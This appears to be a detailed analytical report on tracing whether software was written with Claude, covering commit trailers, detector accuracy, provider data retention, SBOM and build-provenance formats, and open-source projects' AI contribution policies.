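A record made during the work can directly show which model was used, even if the code later changes. Coding tools leave some of these records in the repository, while employers and model providers hold others. These records can often confirm that a team used Claude, but they are much weaker evidence that it didn't, because users can turn many of them off and others disappear within weeks.

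### Who writes the commit trailer

The clearest trace is a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of a commit message. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code ends its commit messages with `Co-Authored-By:`, the name of the model in use at the time (such as Claude Sonnet 5) and an Anthropic email address. It also adds "Generated with Claude Code" to pull request descriptions. Both are on by default, but a developer can use a settings file to remove them or replace them with any other text.

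The trailer names the model that made the commit, which may not be the one that wrote the code. If Claude writes a module and the developer commits it by hand, the commit has no trailer. If another company's agent writes the module and Claude Code only commits it, the trailer names Claude.

Claude Code can also run other companies' models. When it can't match the model to any Claude model, it lists the co-author as "Claude Code" in the commit trailer. A contractor with that trailer in its commit history has used an Anthropic product, which it may have to report, but a permitted model may have written the code. Anyone can also type a trailer by hand.

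Other tools have similar traces with different defaults. In the forum thread *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that it had started adding itself to commits as a co-author, and a reply pointed to the setting that stops it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting the Copilot assistant in three consecutive releases. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, OpenAI's Codex has a trailer that engineers can disable, and as of March administrators had no way to enforce it.

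Some agents work under their own accounts, called bot accounts, which are very reliable evidence of agent use when they appear. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found no false positives among the bot-account matches they checked by hand. But Claude Code usually commits under the developer's name. Of the 850,157 Claude Code commits they found up to late 2025, 28,154 (3.3%) came from its bot account. They found almost all the rest through text in the commit messages, and users can switch that text off.

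### What squashing and copying remove

Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, replacing its commits with a single new one. Whether the trailers survive depends on the hosting site and its settings. GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019) explains that GitHub credits every commit's author as a co-author of the new commit, which helps identify an agent that committed under its own account. But a project can make the pull request's title alone the default message, according to GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022), and the person merging can edit the message.

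A GitLab user reported that squashing commits there drops the co-author lines of the original commits. The request, *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message*, gives Claude Code as an example of a tool whose credit is lost this way.

Squashing helps explain why counts of AI-written work depend so much on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with an independent collection of pull requests:

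| Agent | Pull requests found | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two collections cover somewhat different periods, but that can't explain gaps this large. Codex and Cursor mostly submitted their work through pull requests that maintainers then squashed, while Claude Code mostly committed directly. An auditor therefore needs access to the pull requests on the hosting site as well as the repository.

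Copying code into another repository removes more of its history than squashing commits does. If a company copies a Claude-written module from a commercial product into a defence product, the new repository shows one ordinary commit by whoever copied it. The trailers naming Claude remain in the old repository, which the defence customer may never see.

### Instruction and settings files

Developers often keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents in the repository. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while several agents share the AGENTS.md format. A developer may write the file or have the agent generate it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them.

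A CLAUDE.md file suggests somebody planned to use Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude wrote anything. In Khosravani and Mockus' latest data, 63.6% of projects with Claude configuration files also had commits with traces of Claude. A missing CLAUDE.md is even weaker evidence that Claude wasn't used, particularly since September, when Claude Code began supporting AGENTS.md. By then, most projects adding agent instructions were already starting with AGENTS.md.

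The setting that turns off the trailer can also be missing from the repository. Anthropic says that a developer's personal settings stay on their own computer and that Claude Code keeps a project's local settings file out of commits.

A commit can lack a trailer crediting an AI because some projects tell agents not to add one. Zarzycki found that, among agent instruction files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. These figures are approximate because a Claude model sorted the rules and Zarzycki checked only a small sample by hand.

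### What a scanner can and can't see

A scanner that checks compliance with the Pentagon's ban could use much the same rules as researchers. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) searches the full commit history, on every branch, for four signs of an AI tool: the account that made the change, the author's name, the author's email address and the co-author trailers. A scanner could also look for Claude's instruction files and the "Generated with Claude Code" line. It could run the same search on the public repositories of a product's open source dependencies. A genuine Claude trailer there would show that Claude contributed to that dependency.

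Searching commit histories for signs of AI use would miss a lot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says such searches give only a minimum estimate of AI use, since they can't detect edits made inside a code editor, tools that leave no marks, or traces lost when commits are squashed.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise agents' commits without these signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, hid the signatures and trained detectors on what was left. The best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human one 85.9% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so most of the detector's flags would be wrong. In a history of 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, it would flag about 88 at its chosen threshold. Only 29 of those flags would be correct, and the detector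 would miss the other 30 agent commits.

The true precision may be a little higher, because some of the false alarms could be agents' work that someone committed without a trailer. But most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, one detector's score fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer could therefore hide much of the evidence by writing shorter messages and making smaller commits.

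### How much use goes undeclared

Nobody can count undeclared use directly, though several studies suggest that it is common. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) measured disclosure in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects. The median quantum project disclosed AI use in 0.43% of its 2026 pull requests, and the median project in the other group did so in 4.56%. In JetBrains' survey, 90% of professional developers used coding agents every week. These are different groups of programmers, and research software may use less AI, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

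Disclosure also depends heavily on individual habits. In one of the projects, half of all 2026 commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. A project can therefore look open about AI because one person left a default setting on.

*AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of 6,618 pull requests labelled human (5.0%). This figure does not estimate how many others were written with AI but carry no such signs. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that most developers in its data mentioned AI tools in some way, but very few credited them with writing code.

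A commit history can leave it unclear how much of the code AI wrote. In one case, the maintainer of an open source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the case, note that the commits had no agent signature and that the available evidence doesn't show which account is right.

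### Recording authorship line by line

Newer tools try to record authorship as code is written. Git AI, an open source Git extension now part of OpenAI, takes a checkpoint after each edit by a supported agent and compares it with the previous one. It attributes the new lines to the agent, and lines that changed between the agent's runs to a human. When the developer commits, it attaches a note listing which session produced which lines, along with the agent, the model and the human author.

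In the earlier sensor-reading example, such a note would attribute the opening line to model X and the rewritten loop to the engineer. If the engineer had committed X's draft before rewriting it, the older commit's note would still show that X wrote the draft.

Git AI carries its notes over when a developer squashes or rearranges commits, which solves a problem that trailers have. Its known gaps include files renamed with `git mv` and history rewritten with `filter-branch`. A larger gap is that it depends on agents to report their own edits. If a developer pastes in an answer from Claude's website, Git AI would presumably mark it as human. The notes are also stored separately from the code, so a company could hand over a repository without them.

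Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format for such records. Each record identifies a file and a range of lines, and labels the contributor "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". It can also contain a fingerprint of the lines, so that a checker can recognise them after they move. But the model's name is optional, and a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. A project that bans all AI-written code could rely on that record, but a certificate about Claude could not, because the record doesn't show which model was used.

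The specification also leaves open how to store the records and what to do when developers rearrange commits. *Agent Trace* (2026), a review by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams that want better traceability. Even if everyone adopted the specification, it would only help with new code.

### What an employer can look up

A company's records can reveal uses of a model that don't appear in the repository, such as a request to explain an error message. Invoices show whether the company paid for Claude. Claude Code can report usage costs to an employer's monitoring system. Administrators can also block specific models in Claude Code or limit developers to an approved list. These settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer could still use Claude through a browser or another editor.

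Network logs can show connections to Anthropic's servers. They are less informative when the company reaches Claude through a cloud provider, because the connection then goes to Amazon or Google, which the company may also use for other things. The same problem arises with an editor that offers several models and sends every request through its own servers. An auditor would need that editor's usage records to see which model a developer chose.

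Developers' computers may hold the conversations themselves. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* states that Claude Code may store sessions on the user's device for up to 30 days, a period that users can change. A search soon after the work could find the exact prompts and answers, but six months later it would probably find nothing, whether or not the developer had used Claude.

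None of these records cover a developer's own phone or laptop. They also belong to the company making the claim, so an outside auditor would have to check that nobody had removed anything.

### Comparing code with what the model wrote

A provider could in principle compare a contractor's code with its model's past output. It could strip out the comments, replace variable names with placeholders and cut the remaining code into overlapping runs of ten tokens. It would turn each run into a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, and look for the same hashes in the model's stored output. The result would be

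score = matching runs / all runs in the submitted code.

A function of 40 tokens has 31 overlapping runs of ten tokens. If the developer changes one token in the middle, up to ten runs stop matching and the score can fall to 68%. Changing every tenth token, four in all, brings it to zero. Shorter runs would survive more editing but would also match more code by coincidence.

The provider would have to avoid two kinds of false match. Claude has probably given thousands of customers the same ordinary loop, so the search should cover only the contractor's accounts. Claude may also repeat existing code when it edits a file, so its output can match lines that a person wrote first. To exclude those matches, the provider would need the prompts as well as the outputs.

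Anthropic and OpenAI have announced detectors that look for watermarks, but neither appears to offer a search of stored outputs. Anthropic could not run a complete search today because it soon deletes most of the data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for developers who send requests directly to its models, with exceptions for legal requirements, enforcement of its usage policy and other agreed terms. The Department gave contractors 180 days to comply, so a search on the last day would have covered only the final 30.

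Some companies have contracts under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and outputs, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, its Fable models require storage by default, and Anthropic may keep sessions flagged for a policy violation for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks for these customers. Those results might show that a company sent requests, but they wouldn't contain the code Claude wrote.

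Anthropic may also lack the relevant records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider processes the data. An auditor would have to ask Amazon or Google for those records. If a developer uses Claude inside another company's product, Anthropic's logs may list only that company as the customer.

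Personal accounts are even harder to check because an employer may not know they exist. A user can delete a conversation at any time, and Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

### Which records support a claim of non-use

Few traces in a repository would show every time a particular team used Claude during a given period. Company logs can give a more complete record if logging was on at the time.

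| Record | Can it confirm use of Claude? | What an empty record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer naming a Claude model | Yes, unless someone forged it | Very little, since users can remove it |
| CLAUDE.md or Claude settings | Suggests use | Almost nothing |
| Line-by-line record | Yes, with the lines, if it names the model | No edits by supported agents, if every computer ran the tool |
| Invoices and account usage | Yes, but not which code | No use through the accounts checked |
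| Network and device logs | Often | No visible use on the monitored computers and networks |
| Provider's stored prompts and outputs | Yes, often with the code | No use through known accounts while the data still existed |

Suppose five engineers worked on a contract from September to November, only on company computers that blocked Claude and logged every connection. If the logs are complete and the company's cloud and editor accounts show no requests to Claude, the company has good grounds to say that nobody used Claude on those systems during those months. It has much weaker grounds to say that the engineers never used Claude for the work, because one of them could have asked it a question on a personal phone. The logs also wouldn't cover code the team brought in from earlier projects or outside packages.

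## Does a software bill of materials record which model wrote the code?

An auditor investigating a product's outside packages first needs a list of them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. It normally shows which project or company supplied each component, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. The two main SBOM formats can include that information, though current US guidance doesn't list it as something to record.

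### One component's entry

An SBOM might contain this entry, slightly simplified, for an invented package that reads sensors:

```json
{
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "sensor-kit",
    "supplier": {"name": "Sensor Kit Project"},
    "name": "sensor-kit",
    "version": "2.4.1",
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/sensor-kit@2.4.1",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41..."}],
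    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "MIT"}}]
  }],
  "dependencies": [{"ref": "sensor-kit", "dependsOn": ["numpy"]}]
}
```

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Which release is this? |
| Supplier | Which organisation or project provides it? |
| Package URL (`purl`) | Under what identifier can a database look it up? |
| Hash | Is the file I have identical to the one on the list? |
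| Licence | On what terms may I use it? |
| Dependencies | What else does it need? |

The supplier field comes closest to recording authorship, but the supplier would still be the Sensor Kit Project if the maintainer of this package had asked Claude to write all of it. The hash can be used to detect any change to the file, but not to identify who or what wrote it.

### The US minimum and the two formats

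The current American baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July 2026 with 17 partner agencies. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the number of data fields rose from seven to 17. Eight of the fields describe components. "Component producer" replaces "supplier name", which left it unclear whether distributors counted. The producer is the entity that "creates, defines, and identifies components", and an SBOM should name only one organisation per component.

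The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, and two of them are easy to misread. The "SBOM author" is whoever made the list, and the "SBOM tool name" is the program that generated it. Even if Claude had written an entire product, Claude's name would not appear in either field unless someone had also used it to make the list.

CISA wants an SBOM to list every component, including transitive dependencies. If a package turns out to be faulty and isn't on the list, a customer could then conclude that the product is safe from that fault. The same reasoning can support a claim that a product is "without Claude" in the narrowest sense, that Claude does not run inside it. It can't support a claim about who or what wrote the code, because that isn't a required field. SBOM authors must say when required information is unknown or withheld, but they can leave this out without comment.

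CISA treats code that a developer pastes from another project as effectively a dependency, which the SBOM author may list as a local copy of that project. Code that Claude generates usually has no identifiable source project, so the SBOM author can't list it this way.

The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard, and the format can describe machine learning models. SPDX has AI and dataset profiles and can link a model to its training data.

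CycloneDX can also list the outside services a program calls, with their addresses. A thorough SBOM in that format would therefore show that a product sends text to Claude.

### Models in the product and models that wrote it

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to AI systems. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for one. They cover datasets, infrastructure and security, as well as the name, version, producer, training and known limitations of each model "used by the AI system". *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, likewise describes a map of the components deployed within an AI system.

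Suppose a contractor's engineers write by hand a program that uses Claude to summarise sensor readings. Its AI bill of materials should list Claude. Suppose Claude then writes every line of a second program, which only averages the readings. That program runs no model, so it isn't an AI system and needs only an ordinary SBOM, which doesn't list Claude. A customer who used these documents to enforce a ban on Claude-written code would reject the handwritten program and accept the one Claude wrote.

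The G7's elements cover the origins of data and models in more detail than the origins of code. They include a model's lineage, such as any model used for distillation (training one model on another's output), and the methods used to create synthetic data. If a product contained a small model trained on Claude's output, the product's AI bill of materials could show the connection. That would be evidence about the broadest of the six meanings of "without model X", but only for models inside the product. The bill would not list a coding model that was trained on Claude's output and wrote the product's code but never ran in the product.

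### Fields that could name an AI author

SPDX has no relationship specifically for AI authorship, but some of its general ones could serve. In SPDX's *RelationshipType*, `usesTool` connects an item to a tool, and SPDX's *LifecycleScopeType* lets the SBOM author specify that the connection applies during development. In simplified form, an entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "from": "readings.py",
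  "relationshipType": "usesTool",
  "to": ["Model X"],
  "scope": "development"
}
```

This would record that someone used X while developing the file, without showing whether X wrote the code or only explained an error message. That suits the defence contract clause, which is also about use. For a claim about delivered lines, `generates` or `modifiedBy` would be more precise.

Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 relationship types in the release candidate, up from 59, and lists new profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations.

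The formulation section of CycloneDX describes the workflows, tasks and steps that produced something. A company could name Claude there as a tool in one of the steps. CycloneDX "citations" identify who supplied a piece of information in the SBOM, not who wrote the software. The format's reserved AI properties cover models, tokenizers and prompts.

CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Version 2.0 can describe which tools a coding agent may call and where a person must approve its actions. Its record of "observed behavior" covers what the delivered system does, so it doesn't show who wrote the code.

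CycloneDX also lets an organisation write its own standard in machine-readable form, and suppliers can respond with signed claims, evidence and counter-evidence. The Department of War could use this to publish a single definition of "no use of Claude" so that contractors no longer receive differing forms, though they would still have to find the evidence.

SBOMs probably rarely name a model as a development tool, though nobody appears to have counted how many do. SBOM generators work largely from package managers' files, which list package names and versions but don't normally record coding assistants. Someone would have to add the model by hand or build a tool to do it. A research proposal, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), extends CycloneDX to trace the contributions of AI agents.

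For now, developers who disclose AI help mostly do so outside the SBOM, for instance with the "Assisted-By" commit label recommended by OpenInfra, the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 SBOMs, discloses in a note at the end that Claude Code helped write the program that scanned them, and points to the project's version history for the full record.

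### What a signed build proves

An SBOM is a list that somebody compiled, possibly long after the event. Build provenance is an attestation that a build service signs as it turns source code into a program. Three projects supply the usual parts: in-toto provides a format for signed statements about each step, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance, and Sigstore provides free signing and a public log called Rekor. A typical sequence has four steps:

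1. The build service fetches a particular commit, builds the program and computes the hash of the finished file.
2. It writes a statement containing that hash, the repository and commit, the build instructions and its own identity.
3. It signs the statement. Sigstore ties the signature to the identity of the build job through a certificate that lasts only minutes, and Rekor keeps a public entry that nobody can quietly change.
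4. The customer hashes the program it received and compares the result with the statement. It also checks that the signature belongs to a build service it trusts, that the log contains the entry, and that the repository and commit are the expected ones.

For a small program, the signed statement might contain the following:

```text
program:     sensor-app.tar.gz, SHA-256 4be1d0...
built by:    the contractor's build service
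source:      repository sensor-app, commit 7c3d9a...
finished:    3 November 2026, 14:02 UTC
```

If every check succeeds and nobody has compromised the build service, the customer knows that the program was built from the stated commit. This helps an audit, because searching the contractor's repository for traces of Claude is of little use if the program was built from a different repository.

But the proof starts at the commit. The build service receives files and has no information about how the text got into them, so its signature is equally valid for code that an engineer typed, pasted from Claude or accepted from another company's agent. According to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), these systems show who performed which build or release step on which inputs, but don't model AI-assisted development in detail. The paper's own system starts earlier in the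 process and records successive states of the code on a blockchain, though the paper acknowledges that someone could still fabricate a state before committing it.

SLSA has since extended its requirements to source control, adding a "source track" with four levels in version 1.2. The first level requires a version control system. The second requires a continuous history that nobody can rewrite, with a signed record of each new revision. The third requires the hosting system to enforce the organisation's own rules on protected branches, and the fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to those branches.

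A history that nobody can rewrite would stop a contractor from deleting Claude's trailers from a protected branch after the ban, but it would not add trailers that the developer had switched off beforehand. The two-person rule doesn't detect Claude either, since an engineer who submits Claude's code and a colleague who approves it satisfy the rule.

Signed commits have the same limit. *PromptMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking code, argues that every commit should carry a signature tied to a verified identity, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The signature is meant to make someone accountable for the code, and an engineer can take responsibility for code they didn't write.

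### How complete are real SBOMs?

SBOMs often lack even the information they are supposed to contain. CISA wrote in July that recipients can now expect accurate SBOM data because the tools have improved so much since 2021, but recent measurements give less reason for confidence.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two common SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy, on Rust and JavaScript projects. On the Rust projects, Syft found all the dependencies and Trivy found 83.85%. On the JavaScript projects, Syft found only 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. Both tools produced an empty SBOM when the project had no lockfile, the file where a package manager records the exact versions it chose.

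Suppliers are even harder to identify. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool was less than 20% accurate on both suppliers and licences. In the same study, 74.4% of detected dependent packages declared no explicit version. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically and found no supplier information and uneven reporting of versions. Other generators had different weaknesses; Microsoft's tool, for example, gave more complete version information but covered fewer components.

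These gaps matter because an SBOM could help most with a claim about Claude by letting an auditor search the dependencies' own histories. The auditor would use the list to find each package's repository and look there for Claude's trailers, so they would miss any package that isn't listed. Where the version is missing, the auditor couldn't tell whether a commit by Claude came before or after the release that the contractor uses.

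Someone can also leave components out of an SBOM deliberately. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites work showing that attackers can manipulate an SBOM's contents by exploiting the way tools read package files. The signature that CISA now asks for shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but CISA's minimum elements don't include checks of accuracy and completeness. CISA suggests that recipients look for unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program. Such a tool might find a hidden package, but it would not identify the model that helped write it.

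### What American and European rules require

US federal agencies used to need a signed self-attestation from the producer of certain outside software before they could use it, on a common form developed by CISA, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The producer attested to secure development practices, including keeping provenance for its own code and outside components as far as feasible, but the form had no question about which models had helped write the code.

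The Trump administration dismantled this system in two stages. In June 2025 the President cancelled a plan for contractors to send CISA machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence to check. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget director withdrew the requirement for the form itself. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the earlier process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

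Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may use the old form and write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier material as discretionary resources. *PromptMark* is therefore out of date where it presents proof of authorship and build integrity as a general condition of selling software to the US government.

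Less than six weeks after Vought's memo, Hegseth made the determinations that led to the Claude certificates. Under the memo, each agency is to set demands that match its own risks, so the two decisions are compatible. But contractors now have to make claims about one company's model with no government-wide attestation to attach them to. Some defence programmes do ask for detailed lists of components. In *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025), Greenberg Traurig expected companies seeking work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme to need these lists throughout their supply chains.

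The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Its main obligations apply from December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the packages a product uses directly. A manufacturer can therefore leave out the transitive dependencies, whose authors it is least likely to know.

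## How far has AI-written code spread through open source, and can projects keep it out?

A contractor with a complete list of its dependencies still doesn't know who or what wrote them. It could estimate the chance that Claude helped write one if it knew how common Claude's code is in open source packages. Measurements show rapid growth, but most cover public repositories in general, few of which end up in a product.

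### Counting labelled code

The most recent figures rely on labels such as Claude Code's commit trailer. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, samples the newest public pull requests on GitHub and counts how many carry an agent's label. The index's November edition, *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), also breaks the count down by tool. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) compares Claude Code's commits with all public commits on GitHub in the same week. Khosravani and Mockus measured AI's share of commits in projects with at least one commit credited to AI.

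| Date | Sample | Share with an AI label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1,990 pull requests | 17.8% | Amplifying |
| Early November 2026 | 1,805 pull requests | 21%, with Claude Code alone at 19.4% | Amplifying |
| One week in March 2026 | 57.8 million commits | About 5%, with Claude Code alone at 4.5% | AI Focus |
| March 2026 | Commits in projects that use AI | 6.7%, up from 1.6% in December 2025 | Khosravani and Mockus |
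| One week in autumn 2025 | 27.7 million commits | Claude Code alone at 0.7% | AI Focus |

Every figure in the table is best read as a lower bound on AI use, because developers can switch labels off and squashing commits can remove them. The figures also cover only new work. Most of the code in an old project predates these tools, so AI's share of all existing code must be much smaller than its share of this month's pull requests.

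The drop from 21% to 17.8% may not be a real decline. Sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way, and the November sample covered only two short periods. For October as a whole, Amplifying reports that 30.1% of public pull requests in 32 programming languages carried an agent's mark.

Amplifying also credits Claude Code with 83% of all labelled output, which exaggerates its lead because the total adds Claude Code's commits to Codex's pull requests, and one pull request can contain dozens of commits. Counting only pull requests that agents opened, Amplifying gives Codex 5.1 million and Claude Code 4.2 million. Those totals are hard to reconcile with its report that Claude Code marked 1.6 million pull requests in a single week of October.

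Studies also differ in their absolute counts. Khosravani and Mockus found about 1.7 million Claude Code commits up to April 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which collected commits with Claude's trailer from GitHub, found 7.8 million in the tool's first 13 months. The gap may partly exist because Khosravani and Mockus tried to count copied repositories only once and because their data is missing recent commits. Trends within each source are more reliable than comparisons between sources.

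### Estimating the unlabelled share

Researchers need a detector to estimate how much AI-written code carries no label. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, collected Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed, to be sure that people had written them. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the human-written functions from the AI-written ones and ran it on functions that GitHub users had created or substantially changed.

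*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a study which estimated that AI was writing about 29–30% of the Python functions by US contributors by the end of 2024. Claude Code did not exist yet, so the share has probably risen since. The estimate is far above the 5% of public commits that carried an AI label more than a year later. The two figures cover different people and units of work, but unlabelled AI use probably explains much of the gap.

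A classifier that is unreliable on one function can still give a good estimate for a population, because its errors have a predictable effect on the total. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of human-written functions, catches 80% of AI-written ones, and flags 31% of a sample of 100,000. The correction given earlier for detectors puts the AI-written share at

(0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30,

with a sampling error of less than half a percentage point. Yet nearly a quarter of the flagged functions would be human-written.

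The old functions are useful for measuring false positives, since any flag on a 2018 function must be wrong. But programmers' habits may have changed since 2018, and code that a developer requests and then edits may look different from the functions two models wrote for an experiment. If the classifier in this example really caught only 60% of AI-written functions, the true share would be 42%. The method also doesn't show which model wrote the code.

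### Widely used packages

No published study appears to measure how many widely used packages contain Claude's code, but the closest evidence suggests that some do. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found coding agents in projects at every stage of maturity, including those of established organisations. Zarzycki's survey found instruction files for agents in about a quarter of popular, active repositories.

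AI World tracked pull requests in critical open source projects and found that human-authored work declined for two months in a row after March 2026. It calculated that, at that pace, agents would write more pull requests than people within a year. Two months is too little data to support that forecast, which AI World itself calls "seemingly unrealistic".

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the nearly finished version 7.3 carried a tag disclosing AI help, and kernel developers believe actual use is much higher. If AI helped with 40% of the commits, for example, developers left the tag off three-quarters of the AI-assisted ones.

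### The chance that 800 packages are all free of Claude's code

ACT's hypothetical contractor uses more than 800 open source packages, and the average application in Black Duck's audits had 1,180 components. Suppose that 2% of packages contain some code written by Claude. If packages are independent of each other, the chance that none of the 800 does is

0.98^800 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. For 1,180 packages it is about one in 23 billion. To have an even chance of using 800 clean packages, the contractor would need Claude's code to be in no more than about one package in 1,150.

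The 2% figure is only an illustration. Khosravani and Mockus found AI-credited commits from December 2025 to April 2026 in 315,426 projects, about 0.2% of the repositories in their collection. But most public repositories are personal experiments or abandoned work, unlike the packages in a commercial product. For popular, active packages, 2% is more likely too low than too high.

Assuming independence understates the chance of a clean product, as it does with a detector's errors. One maintainer or company may publish dozens of small packages and use the same tools on all of them. Suppose the 800 packages form 200 groups of four, and each group either contains Claude's code throughout or not at all. The chance that all are clean rises to 1.8%, or to 45% with 40 groups of 20.

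Differences in how active the packages are matter much less. If half of the 800 are dormant and contain none of Claude's code, and each of the others has a 4% chance of containing some, the chance that all 800 are free of it is still only about one in 12 million.

Pinning dependencies to old versions helps more. Developers often pin a dependency, meaning they tell the package manager to keep using one version. A version that came out before Claude Code's first release in February 2025 can't contain that agent's work, whatever the maintainers have done since. If a product pins 600 of its 800 packages to versions that old, only the other 200 could contain it, and the chance that they are all clean is again 1.8%. If it pins 760, the chance that the other 40 are all clean is 45%.

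Those versions might still contain code that a maintainer copied from Claude's chatbot, which Anthropic opened to the general public in July 2023. A contractor that pins its packages to old versions to keep Claude's code out will also miss later fixes for known security flaws, unless someone rewrites each fix for the old version.

### A signed promise about origin

Many open source projects already make contributors sign a statement about where their code came from. The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which Linux developers adopted in 2004, is a short text that a contributor accepts by adding a `Signed-off-by:` line with their name and email address to each commit. The contributor certifies that at least one of these is true:

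- (a) They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open source licence and that they have the right to submit.
- (c) Someone who certified one of these points gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

A final clause acknowledges that the contribution and the sign-off are public and will stay on record.

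The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is mainly a contributor's promise that they have the right to submit their code. It doesn't cover which tools they used, so a developer who has the right to submit code that Claude drafted can sign it truthfully. Nobody verifies the promise when it is made, but it makes a named person answerable. For that reason, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code.

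QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, drew a stricter conclusion from the same certificate. The patch that introduced its ban in 2025, *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, argues that contributors can't credibly certify clause (b) or (c) for AI-generated code. Models are trained on code under many licences, and there is no consensus on how those licences affect the output. The argument would lose its force if courts ruled that they don't restrict it.

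### What the bans cover

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written contributions, but gives no count. Zarzycki's finding on instruction files makes that doubtful for popular projects. The projects that do have bans define them differently:

| Project | Rule | What contributors declare | How maintainers check |
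|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Ban on AI-generated and AI-assisted contributions (2024) | Their right to submit the code | Ordinary review and trust |
| NetBSD | AI-generated code needs the core team's written approval (2024) | AI-generated code, when they seek approval | Ordinary review and trust |
| QEMU | Ban on AI-generated content (2025), with a proposal to relax it (2026) | DCO sign-off | Maintainers reject what they know or suspect to be AI-generated |
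| Linux kernel | AI-written code allowed | DCO sign-off and, in the cover letter, the tools used | Review, with questions to the contributor |

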